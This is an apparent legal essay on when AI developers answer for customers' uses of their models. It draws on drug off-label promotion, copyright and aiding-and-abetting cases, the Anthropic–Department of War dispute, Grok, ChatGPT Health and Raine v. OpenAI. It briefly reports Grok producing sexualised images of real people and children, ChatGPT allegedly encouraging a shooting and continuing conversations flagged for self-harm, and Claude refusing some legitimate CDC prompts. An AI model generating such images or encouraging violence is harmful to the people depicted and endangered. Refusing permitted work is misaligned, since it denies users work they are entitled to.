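Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the agreed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic relaxed its usage policy for them to permit offensive cyber operations, among other things, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see the Department's prompts.

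In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and it publicly refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws and announced that military contractors could not do business with it.

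Anthropic's case was largely about what its product could do. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said the limits came from knowing how the models behave and fail, not from second-guessing military operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the Department switch to another supplier. The company added that removing the limits would contradict its values.

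The Department argued that military decisions belong to the government and that a vendor should have no veto over lawful conduct. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. If so, a commander would understandably object. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's role in a military operation. Media reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the later appeal. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Department the company had no objection to that use.

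Some of the premises about off-label prescribing favour the Department, and others favour Anthropic. The Department knows its own operations far better than any software company does, and it answers to Congress and the courts. Anthropic probably knows more about how Claude fails. The people whom a mistaken strike would kill, or whose records a surveillance programme would collect, are outside the contract, much like people who eat the animals a vet treats. The dispute depends mainly on whether existing law protects those outsiders well enough. If it does, "all lawful uses" is a reasonable demand, but if the law has fallen behind the technology, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few checks available.

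The courts did not have to settle that question, because neither side disputed that the Department could choose another vendor. They ruled on the penalties. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. Judge Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the first of the two laws, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert military systems. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract, which suggests that he did not suspect the company of sabotage.

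On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas read this 2018 law as covering a supplier that manipulates its product in a way that could deny the customer its function, whatever the supplier's motives. Bot Mutiny recounts that Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch", and that the court replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version. The majority also held that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of Anthropic's opinions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court took seriously the risk that an overly constrained model could shut down and cause an operation to fail.

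Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her reading seems better suited to usage policies in general. A customer that knows about a restriction before it signs can plan around it or buy elsewhere, which it cannot do with a hidden defect. The majority's worry about unpredictability also supports restricting use. At the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas was concerned that the model might not work as the government wanted. Anthropic gave much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

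On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

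Neither court held that Anthropic had to permit the two uses. In a rough parallel from medicine, Pfizer restricted distribution of several of its drugs in 2016 to keep prisons from using them in executions, which were legal in many states. Section 396 protects practitioners from the FDA, but it does not require a manufacturer to sell to everyone for every lawful purpose.

A supplier's refusal does much less damage when the customer can use another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors, which weakens the complaint that Anthropic was holding it hostage. Clinics also have some choice now, because the big developers' rules on medical use differ. If every capable model came with the same prohibition, the developers would in effect decide which lawful uses of AI were possible, and customers would have a much stronger complaint.

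Developers can also relax a restriction for a customer who is qualified to work without it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts. It was using the ordinary commercial model, which has stricter safeguards than the government version. Once Anthropic learned of this, it worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work, and left the safeguards in place for everyone else.

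## Promoting a use and merely tolerating it

A manufacturer that knows doctors are prescribing its drug off-label can usually keep selling it. But it may commit a crime if its sales staff urge doctors to prescribe the drug that way, even though the prescriptions themselves are still lawful. A supplier promotes a use when it encourages that use through words, design or sales conduct. It tolerates a use when it knows about it and continues to supply the product without encouraging it. AI developers will often be somewhere between the two.

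### Why promotion changes the manufacturer's position

US food and drug law does not expressly ban promoting off-label uses, as the court acknowledged in *Amarin v. FDA* (2015), but prosecutors can prosecute it indirectly. A drug needs approval, and adequate directions on its label, for each use its maker intends, and promoting a new use is evidence that the company intends it. Because the new use has neither approval nor directions, the drug is "misbranded" and shipping it across state lines is a crime. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or three if the seller meant to defraud or mislead, or is a repeat offender.

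The rule exists because evidence that a drug works for one condition doesn't guarantee that it works for another. If a manufacturer could get approval for one narrow use and then advertise ten more, it would have little reason to run trials for the other ten.

Abbott Laboratories pleaded guilty in 2012 to misbranding Depakote, which the FDA had approved for treating epileptic seizures and bipolar mania and for preventing migraines. Abbott paid $1.5 billion in all, including a $500 million criminal fine. According to the Justice Department's announcement, the company had trained a special sales force to sell Depakote to nursing homes to control agitation in dementia patients, without credible evidence that it was safe or effective for them. Abbott also paid pharmacies rebates that rose as the homes they served used more Depakote.

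The case of a sinus device called Stratus, *United States v. Facteau* (Lipez, 2023), is more useful for AI because much of the evidence was about design. Stratus was a small balloon with tiny holes, made by Acclarent. The FDA cleared it in 2006 as a spacer to hold a sinus open after surgery and moisten it with saline. But Acclarent had designed it to release a steroid called Kenalog over two weeks, and the holes were sized to suit Kenalog, so saline ran straight out. The FDA told Acclarent that it would need a new clearance for use with drugs, but Acclarent never completed the study it needed to apply for one.

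Surgeons were free to use steroids in Stratus, but Acclarent promoted that use without approval. Trainers taught sales staff "probing" questions that would lead surgeons to ask about steroids. At a 2008 conference, staff on the American side of the company's booth avoided discussing unapproved uses and sent surgeons who asked about them to colleagues on the international side, who explained them. In training sessions, surgeons practised filling the balloon with Kenalog, a steroid, or with coffee creamer, which looks similar. Sales reached $33.5 million by 2011. A jury acquitted two executives of fraud and conspiracy but convicted them of ten misdemeanours each, and the judge fined them $1 million and $500,000.

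### The free-speech challenge

The government recorded Alfred Caronia, a sales representative, promoting the narcolepsy drug Xyrem for unapproved uses. He argued that if off-label prescribing is lawful, it seemed odd to punish a company for telling doctors the truth about it. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court in New York overturned his conviction. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Loses Battle to Limit Truthful, Non-Misleading Off-Label Promotion of Approved Drugs*, the court interpreted the misbranding law as not covering truthful off-label promotion of an approved drug, because otherwise the law would violate the First Amendment.

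As Lipez explains, the majority accepted that the government can still generally use speech as evidence of intended use. The majority objected that prosecutors had relied only on what Caronia said and had let the jury think that promotion itself was the crime.

Amarin, a drug company, then sought protection from prosecution in advance. The FDA had approved its fish-oil drug Vascepa for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a fat in the blood. Amarin wanted to tell doctors about a study in people with less extreme levels. The FDA largely conceded that the proposed statements were truthful, but threatened to prosecute because Amarin's purpose was promotional. Judge Paul Engelmayer granted the company preliminary relief, ruling that truthful and non-misleading speech could not be the basis for a misbranding charge. Amarin remained responsible for keeping its statements accurate as new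 evidence appeared, and the ruling did not protect misleading claims or promotional conduct other than speech. The parties settled in 2016, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

The executives in the Stratus case relied on both rulings and lost. The trial judge had told the jury that it could not convict "based solely on" truthful promotional statements, but could weigh them with the other evidence. Lipez upheld this instruction, citing a 1993 Supreme Court ruling that the First Amendment allows prosecutors to use speech to prove intent. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. The FDA now relies heavily on the Stratus decision to defend its rules, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communication of Scientific Information* (2025). But admitting such speech as evidence doesn't guarantee a conviction. In an earlier case against Vascular Solutions, the court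 also allowed the speech in, and the jury acquitted the company and its chief executive, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *U.S. v. Facteau*.

These rulings are more alike than they seem. Under either, a prosecutor whose only evidence is an accurate sales pitch has a weak case, but design documents and training manuals would make it much stronger. This matters for AI developers because they make many design decisions and usually record them. The First Amendment does not protect advertising for illegal activity, so a company that promoted a criminal use of its model could not rely on Caronia.

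### What a company may tell doctors

In January 2025 the FDA described a middle course between promotion and silence in *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information on Unapproved Uses*. A company may send journal articles, clinical guidelines, textbook material and extracts from digital reference services to doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other professionals who prescribe or administer treatments to individual patients. It may also include its own presentation of the findings. The studies must be scientifically sound. If the company follows this course, the FDA does not intend to treat the communication, "standing alone", as evidence of a new intended use. The communication would also not be enough to establish a new intended use when combined with the company's knowledge that doctors already use the product that way.

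The company should tell the recipient:

- that the FDA has not approved the use, and that nobody has established its safety and effectiveness
- which uses the FDA has approved, and what the current labelling contains, including any warnings about the unapproved use
- any serious risks relevant to the use, including those the company knows of that are not on the label
- which authors the company employed or paid
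- the study's important limitations, and any sound studies that reached conflicting conclusions

It should also keep this material apart from its ordinary advertising. On a website, for example, the FDA recommends putting it on a separate page, with no direct link from the promotional page.

The policy does not cover messages to patients or the general public. It also excludes company presentations that use celebrity endorsements, jingles, slogans, gifts such as pens, or emotional appeals unrelated to the science. One of the FDA's examples of such an appeal is a picture of a basket of puppies. "Click here to access the full article for free!" is acceptable, but "Click here to start improving your patients' lives today" is not, because it assumes the benefit that the study is supposed to test. Falling outside the policy does not make a message illegal, but the company loses the FDA's assurance.

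The FDA also tells companies to stop sending out studies that later evidence has refuted. Doctors once gave certain heart-rhythm drugs to heart attack survivors, believing the drugs would help them live longer. A controlled trial found that the drugs corrected the rhythm but multiplied deaths by about two and a half. An AI developer should likewise stop circulating favourable test results for a model it has since changed.

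The guidance is final but not yet in operation. In March 2026 the FDA's web page still described it as "not for current implementation" while the White House budget office reviewed its information-collection provisions, and Pharma Marketing Network's *Off-Label or On-Target* described it the same way in August. Separate rules cover communications with insurers and similar bodies, and the FDA published a new draft of them in June 2026. Liebman (2026) notes in *FDA Updates 8-Year-Old Payor Communications Guidance* that the draft contains the same "standing alone" limit for economic information, so even a compliant message can still be used as evidence in combination with other evidence.

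Vanda Pharmaceuticals objects to the required disclosures. It sued in April 2025 because it wants to send doctors three studies of its sleep drug Hetlioz as a treatment for jet lag, and it believes those studies establish that the drug is safe and effective. It argues that the FDA is making it express an opinion it doesn't hold. Steptoe's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals Inc. v. FDA* predicted that the agency would answer that the disclosures are only recommendations. Later that year the two sides agreed to pause or drop several disputes, including one over the jet-lag label, according to Fierce Pharma's *Vanda and the FDA make nice, agreeing to squash several disputes*. Vanda is partly right, since people can reasonably disagree about when research has "established" something, but whether the FDA has approved a use is a matter of fact. An AI developer can state similar facts, such as that it has never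 tested its model on children's doses.

**Unsolicited questions.** Doctors also ask companies about off-label uses without prompting. The FDA's 2011 guidance, which is still a draft, lets a company give a truthful and balanced answer, preferably through its medical staff rather than its sales staff. The company should reply privately to the person who asked, as Citeline's *Off-Label Use Discussions Should Stay Off-line, FDA Draft Guidance Says* emphasised at the time. If somebody asks in public, the company should give contact details rather than post the off-label information.

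The question has to be genuinely unsolicited. One Stratus executive argued that the "probing" questions kept his sales staff within the FDA's policy, because the surgeons then raised steroids themselves. The jury was understandably not persuaded. An AI developer's support desk could tell a clinic what it knows about dosing errors without promoting the model for dosing, but not if a salesperson had just suggested that the clinic ask.

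### Copyright's rule for products with many uses

The medical rules depend on a list of approved uses, which a general-purpose model does not have. Copyright law has dealt with other products that have no such list. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony because people were copying television programmes on its Betamax video recorders. The Supreme Court ruled five to four for Sony, holding that a company does not become liable just by selling a product that some buyers use to infringe copyright, so long as the product is capable of substantial lawful uses. Most owners recorded programmes to watch later, which the Court considered fair use.

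Grokster and StreamCast tried the same defence for their free file-sharing software. An expert for the studios estimated that about 90% of the files available through it were copyrighted. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court held unanimously that a company is liable for its users' infringement if it distributes a product with the object of promoting that infringement, as shown by clear expression or other affirmative steps. The Court relied on evidence that the companies had courted former users of Napster, a music-sharing service already notorious for infringement, had made no attempt to develop filters, and earned their money from advertisements, so their income grew with use of the software, which was mostly infringing.

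The Court limited what each of these could prove. If a product has substantial lawful uses, neither a failure to filter nor a business model that profits from heavy use can establish liability without other evidence of intent. Knowing that customers infringe isn't enough, and neither is providing ordinary technical support. The Court again ruled that knowledge alone isn't enough in *Cox v. Sony*, a 2026 case about an internet provider.

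Grokster fits AI better than the medical rules in one respect, because nobody has to approve a product's uses first. But Grokster is about promoting something illegal. Promoting a lawful use of a model, such as monitoring tomato plants, makes it one of the developer's intended uses. The developer then has to take responsibility for how well the model does it.

### A test for AI

A reasonable test for AI would combine the two bodies of law, though no court has adopted it. The table applies this test to a developer whose usage policy excludes drug dosing.

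| Conduct | Example | What it suggests by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | A web page invites clinics to "calculate doses in seconds" | Promotion |
| Named features and templates | The developer's own gallery offers a "children's dose calculator" | Promotion |
| Sales or engineering help | An engineer who knows the purpose rewrites a clinic firm's prompts to produce better doses | Promotion, if the help is specific to the use |
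| Tuning | The developer trains its model on dosing problems | Usually only adds weight |
| Pricing and targets | The developer earns a fee for each dose calculated | Only adds weight |

Advertising that names the use is the easiest case of promotion to identify, and a sales pitch counts as much as a published advertisement. The model's own answers may also promote a use. If a nurse asks a chatbot whether it can work out doses and it readily answers yes, the developer has in effect given the same answer to everyone who asks. A court might hesitate to treat that answer as the company's own statement, but a developer that notices such answers and does nothing will find them harder to disown.

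When a developer names a feature for a particular use, it is usually both making a statement about that use and making a design choice. The Federal Trade Commission took a similar view of a review-writing template offered by Rytr, an AI writing service, in an order it later set aside. Hosting a template that a customer uploaded to a public gallery is different from offering one, at least until the developer puts it on the front page.

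Engineering help counts as promotion if it makes the excluded use work better and the staff know what it is for. Under Grokster, restoring a customer's service after an outage or answering a billing question would not count. If an engineer only adds a check that blocks any dose above the safe maximum, that is closer to the safety warnings that the FDA declines to hold against drug companies, and penalising it would discourage engineers from helping.

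Tuning a model on medical problems is weaker evidence because it may improve the model at many tasks. The holes in the Stratus balloon were strong evidence because they suited the steroid and made the device nearly useless for its official purpose. A comparable model would calculate doses very well and do little else.

Pricing is even weaker evidence that a developer is promoting a use. Almost every developer charges by volume, so it earns money from every use, including the ones it dislikes. But a sales target that names the use should count as heavily as an advertisement, because the developer is instructing its staff to bring the use about.

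In the dosing case as first described, the developer has done none of these things and is only tolerating the feature. That could change if even one account manager started promoting it.

### Grok and sexualised images of real people

In 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, added a "spicy" mode for sexual content to the image and video generator of its model Grok. In late December xAI's social network, X, added a button for editing pictures with Grok, including pictures that other people had posted. Users were soon telling Grok in public replies to put real women in bikinis or transparent clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

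xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, and Musk warned in early January that users who made illegal content would face consequences. He also responded to some of the bikini pictures, including one of himself, with laughing emojis. On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office complained that this turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X announced that it would stop Grok's account there from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers as well. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation the same day and noted that xAI had used the spicy mode in its marketing.

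xAI plainly promoted sexual images. Whether it promoted sexual images of real people without their consent is a harder question, and the two uses need separate answers, because adult fantasy pictures are lawful in many places. The spicy mode is a named feature for the lawful use. The editing button was a general tool, but it put a stranger's photograph one click away from a model known for sexual content, and the company released it without an effective block. Under Grokster, the missing block would only add weight. So would Musk's emojis, which were hardly an advertisement but did come from the head of the company.

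The evidence up to early January probably suggests recklessness more strongly than promotion. xAI's conduct in the five days after 9 January is the hardest to defend. By then it knew what people were doing with the tool, and it responded by limiting the tool on X to paying customers. It may have had an honest reason, since paying users are easier to identify, but from outside this looked a lot like charging for the misuse.

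### ChatGPT Health and "not for diagnosis"

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT for health questions. Users can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health, and ask for help understanding test results, preparing for appointments or choosing a diet. OpenAI said it had worked with more than 260 physicians on the product. It also said the product was meant to support medical care and was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

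OpenAI is promoting this use, not merely tolerating it. It named and advertised the product, tuned it with experts' help, and said in the announcement that 230 million people were already asking ChatGPT about health every week. The company now sells a use that people had found for themselves, much as non-programmers' use of Claude Code led to Cowork. The disclaimer can only mark the boundary between explaining a test result and diagnosing a disease.

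That boundary is thin. Suppose a user connects five years of blood tests and asks why she is always tired. A reply could explain what low ferritin means and suggest asking a doctor about it without contradicting the disclaimer, but telling her that she has iron deficiency and should take a particular dose of iron would contradict it. If the product regularly gave the second kind of reply, the disclaimer would be worth little more than "Not for drug use" on a packet of fake cocaine, though OpenAI would have acted in far better faith than the people who sold the packets.

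The best evidence would be a large sample of ChatGPT Health's answers to people who ask for a diagnosis, and OpenAI is well placed to collect one. Regulators should want to see it before giving the disclaimer much weight. The FDA's approach to scientific communications doesn't help OpenAI because it depends on trained readers who can judge a study's limitations, and most ChatGPT Health users are patients.

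### When long tolerance begins to look like promotion

A company can't prevent a use from counting as intended just by keeping quiet about it. The FDA defended that position in the Federal Register by citing four Supreme Court justices, who had observed that the statute uses the word "intended" and not "claimed".

Supplying a product for lawful off-label use does not become a crime just because it goes on for years. While investigating hospitals that provide gender-affirming care to minors, the Justice Department argued that off-label prescribing could change a drug's intended use and expose others in the supply chain to prosecution. Judge Mary McElroy rejected that theory in May 2026, according to Reed Smith's *Off-Label Prescribing Is Not a Crime*, because nobody can aid and abet a lawful act. Her reasoning would protect a developer that tolerates lawful unintended uses of its model, but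 not one that tolerates crimes such as extortion.

Time therefore shouldn't count for much in itself. It matters more whether the developer has begun to make decisions that only make sense if it wants the use to continue. Suppose that two years after the employee read the log, the clinic-software firm has become one of the developer's largest customers. The finance team includes dosing traffic in its forecasts. The developer has cut off three small firms for the same breach but not this one. An engineer proposes an inexpensive filter that would block dosing requests, and a manager rejects it because it would reduce revenue. The developer still hasn't advertised the use, but it is now protecting it, and a reasonable outsider would conclude that the developer intends it.

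The most damaging of these facts is that the developer refused a cheap filter to protect revenue, because it shows that money influenced a decision. The selective enforcement is nearly as bad, since it suggests that the exclusion in the usage policy applies only to customers the developer can afford to lose. The forecast is much weaker evidence, because any competent finance team predicts income from its largest customers.

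It would be more honest for a developer that wants the business to remove the exclusion, test the model on real dosing problems, publish the error rates and sell the feature openly, subject to whatever medical device rules apply. If the test results are too poor to publish, the developer has a good reason to stop supplying the feature.

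## What counts as knowledge of misuse, and what follows from it

In the dosing case, an employee of the developer opened a log and saw what one customer was doing. Developers usually know much less. They may know only that criminals use AI models in general, or that a program has flagged some traffic as suspicious. These differences matter a great deal in US law, which often doesn't hold a supplier responsible for its customers' crimes even when the supplier knows that some customers are committing them.

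### From a foreseeable risk to a known plan

Data extortion is clearly misuse, so it makes a simpler example than dosing. Suppose a developer sells a coding model through its API. The table lists five things the developer might know about extortion, from the weakest knowledge to the strongest.

| What the developer knows | Example |
|---|---|
| Misuse is foreseeable | A model that finds flaws in software could help somebody break into a hospital's records |
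| Misuse occurs | A random sample of traffic suggests that extortionists hold about one account in 50,000 |
| Warning signs point to one customer | A new account asks how to enter a hospital's network and where hospitals store patient files |
| A particular account is misusing the model | An investigator reads the account's log and finds a ransom note to a clinic that has just reported a break-in |
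| The next act is coming | The same log contains the name of another clinic and a date |

The most important change comes when the evidence begins to point to a particular customer. A developer with only statistics can improve its safeguards for everyone but doesn't know whom to suspend. Warning signs in one customer's use give it someone to investigate, but that customer may be innocent, since a security tester working for a hospital might ask exactly the same questions as a thief.

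A developer can also know what an account has done without knowing what its owner will do next. A woman has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing in part that it could not have known what the gunman planned. That argument will be much stronger if his messages were merely disturbing than if they described a place and a time.

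### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and wilful blindness

A firm has actual knowledge of a fact when someone whose knowledge the law attributes to the firm knows it. A safety investigator's discovery would normally count, because finding misuse is part of the job, but a remark that a receptionist overheard at a party probably would not. A firm has constructive knowledge of a fact when the law treats it as knowing the fact because a reasonable firm in its place would have known. Lawyers often express this standard as "should have known" or "had reason to know".

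Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact that one believes is highly probable. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011, reproduced on FindLaw), a patent case about deep fryers. SEB, a French company, had patented a fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one there without US patent markings and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's. He didn't find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began supplying an American company.

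The lower court had ruled against Pentalpha because the company disregarded a known risk that SEB held a patent. The Supreme Court considered that test too loose. It required that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A reckless person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent person should have known of the risk but did not. Pentalpha still lost, largely because it had withheld information from its own lawyer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the decision was the first in which the Court accepted wilful blindness as a substitute for actual knowledge.

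An AI developer could easily meet the test for wilful blindness. Suppose an analyst tells her manager that an account almost certainly belongs to an extortionist, and he tells her not to open the log because the company would then have to act. The company can hardly claim that it didn't know. But a developer that offers zero data retention to all its business customers is not wilfully blind for that reason alone, since it has no belief about any particular customer. It would be more likely to count as wilfully blind if it turned off the logs for one account just after an analyst had warned about that account.

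The deep fryer case also shows that a company can know all the facts about a use without knowing that the use is unlawful. Pentalpha knew that its customers were selling fryers in the United States, but it avoided finding out whether those sales infringed a patent. The employee who read the dosing log knew what the feature did, but perhaps not whether medical device law allowed it, whereas the illegality of a ransom note is obvious.

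### Whether a firm knows what its machines record

A developer may store millions of conversations that nobody has read. Storing them should not count as actual knowledge, because actual knowledge requires a person to be aware of the misuse. Flags from an automated classifier are harder to assess, and their value depends a lot on how often the classifier is right.

Suppose a classifier checks 10 million conversations a day, 100 of which involve extortion. It flags 90 of those, along with one in every 1,000 harmless conversations. The developer will receive 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones each day, so fewer than one flag in 100 will be right. Until someone reads the flagged conversation, a flag is very weak evidence against the customer.

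If the classifier flags one account fifty times, especially with a high score each time, a reasonable developer would have someone look at that account, so a court could well find constructive knowledge even if nobody did. The case would be stronger if the developer's software automatically suspended other accounts on the same kind of evidence, because the developer would already have decided that such evidence was enough to act on.

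Once an employee reviews a flagged log and understands it, the firm has actual knowledge of its contents. If a rushed reviewer glances at a ransom note and marks it harmless, the firm may not have actual knowledge of the extortion, but it would have a hard time arguing that a reasonable firm would have missed the note's meaning.

An outside complaint is often the easiest kind of notice to prove, because it has a sender and a date. It can also be wrong, or come from a competitor trying to make trouble. A developer that holds the customer's log can usually check a complaint quickly, but one that has released an open-weight model may have nothing to check it against. A developer that receives a detailed complaint and deliberately leaves the log unopened starts to resemble Pentalpha.

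The best-known dispute about automated flags is *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide that April, aged 16. His parents allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his ChatGPT messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that OpenAI never stopped the conversations. OpenAI denied liability that November and attributed his death at least partly to his misuse of ChatGPT.

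If the parents' figures are right, OpenAI's systems held repeated warnings about one boy, not just general statistics about troubled users. Whether OpenAI had actual knowledge would depend on whether any employee read those warnings, but the argument for constructive knowledge doesn't require that anyone did. The court would also need to know how accurate the classifier was in practice, because a 90% score does not necessarily mean that nine in ten such flags are correct.

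Other lawsuits may produce more evidence about what AI companies notice and what they do about it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 new complaints against OpenAI in mid-October. State attorneys general filed eight of them, in separate but coordinated suits, and private plaintiffs filed the other five.

### When a supplier is not responsible for the user's wrong

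A supplier that clearly knows its customers are breaking the law may still not be liable for what they do. The latest Supreme Court ruling on this is *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026).

Cox provides internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Sony and other record companies hired MarkMonitor, whose software traces illegal copying to the internet address it came from. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices. Cox warned subscribers after the second notice, suspended their service if more arrived, and could cut them off permanently after 13. Sony pointed out that in this period Cox had terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified.

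A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion. An appeals court set aside the amount but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to copyright infringement, because it kept providing internet service to people it knew were infringing. In March 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a supplier is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it intended the infringement. That intent can be proved in only two ways, by showing that the supplier actively encouraged infringement, as Grokster did, or that it tailored its service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use. Cox had done neither, since it had discouraged infringement, though weakly, and its internet service has many lawful uses. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it did not make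 Cox liable.

Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, says the Court's majority seemingly rejected a test that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years. Under that test, a supplier was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was too narrow. She would also have allowed claims that a supplier aided and abetted infringement. She wrote that under the majority's rule, a provider would not risk liability by selling a connection to a man who told it that a more scrupulous company had just cut him off for years of piracy.

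In her view, a court can sometimes infer that a supplier intended a wrong when the wrong was practically certain to follow. Her example was someone who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot somebody with it. Cox didn't have that sort of knowledge. A notice identified a connection, but the person using it might be anyone in the household, or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some of Cox's customers were smaller internet providers with thousands of users of their own.

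An AI developer's gap in knowledge is often much smaller than Cox's. If someone uses the developer's own app to plan an extortion, the developer may have both the account and the conversation. It knows less when the extortionist is one of thousands of people using a deployer's product, and the deployer then resembles one of Cox's smaller providers. In the dosing case, though, the deployer built the feature, so the developer knows who is responsible for it.

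None of this would matter in a copyright case under the majority's rule, but the rule may not extend far beyond copyright, because Thomas based it on the Court's copyright precedents and on the Copyright Act, which doesn't expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. Sotomayor is probably right that the rule leaves suppliers with little reason to act on what they know. The rule has a practical defence for internet providers, since cutting off a connection punishes the whole household, but suspending one person's AI account harms far fewer innocent people.

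In other areas of law, the usual question is whether the supplier aided and abetted the wrong. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, alleging that the companies knew the group's supporters were using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and did too little to remove them. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had given the group no special treatment and had no particular connection with the attack. The family also alleged that Google had reviewed and approved Islamic State videos so that it could share advertising revenue with the group. The Court found this allegation insufficient too, because the family had not said how much money was involved or what was in the videos.

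*Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) concerned weaker knowledge of misuse. Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers whose weapons were reaching drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun manufacturers from most lawsuits over criminals' use of their guns, so Mexico had to argue that they had knowingly helped dealers make illegal sales. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, accepted that the manufacturers knew some dealers were breaking the law. But Mexico hadn't identified those dealers or given good grounds for thinking the manufacturers could. The manufacturers also sold to independent distributors, not directly to dealers. Kagan called this indifference rather than assistance. She doubted that even supplying a known rogue dealer would count as assistance if the manufacturer treated that dealer like any other.

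An AI developer that knows only that extortionists hold one in 50,000 of its accounts should therefore be safe from a claim that it aided their crimes. Its liability is harder to determine once it has identified one of the extortionists.

In *Taamneh*, the Court explained that strong evidence of knowledge can make up for weaker evidence of assistance, and vice versa. A model can give a criminal much more specific help than a social network does. It might write the ransom note, correct the code that steals the files and suggest how much to demand. A developer could reply that its model answers everyone in the same way, and the Court accepted a similar point about recommendation algorithms. That reply is persuasive until the developer learns who the extortionist is, but much less so afterwards, because the developer is then choosing to keep helping somebody it knows is committing a crime.

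### When continued supply does count

In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a mail-order drug company's conviction for conspiring with one of its customers, Dr John Tate, who was selling its morphine to addicts and dealers. Tate practised in Calhoun Falls, South Carolina, a community of about 2,000 people. The average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. By late 1939 Direct Sales was sending Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, about 300 times as much morphine as an average doctor used.

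In 1936 the Bureau of Narcotics warned Direct Sales that doctors convicted of drug offences were using the company as a source, and about 27% of the doctors convicted turned out to be its customers. Direct Sales stopped advertising morphine in lots of 5,000 tablets, as the Bureau asked, but kept offering lots of 1,000 at a discount. When Tate ordered 1,000 tablets and another 100 on the same form, the company sent the 1,000 and told him to reorder the other 100 separately. It attached a red sticker suggesting that he think about his future needs and take advantage of the discounts. Tate ordered another 1,000 three days later.

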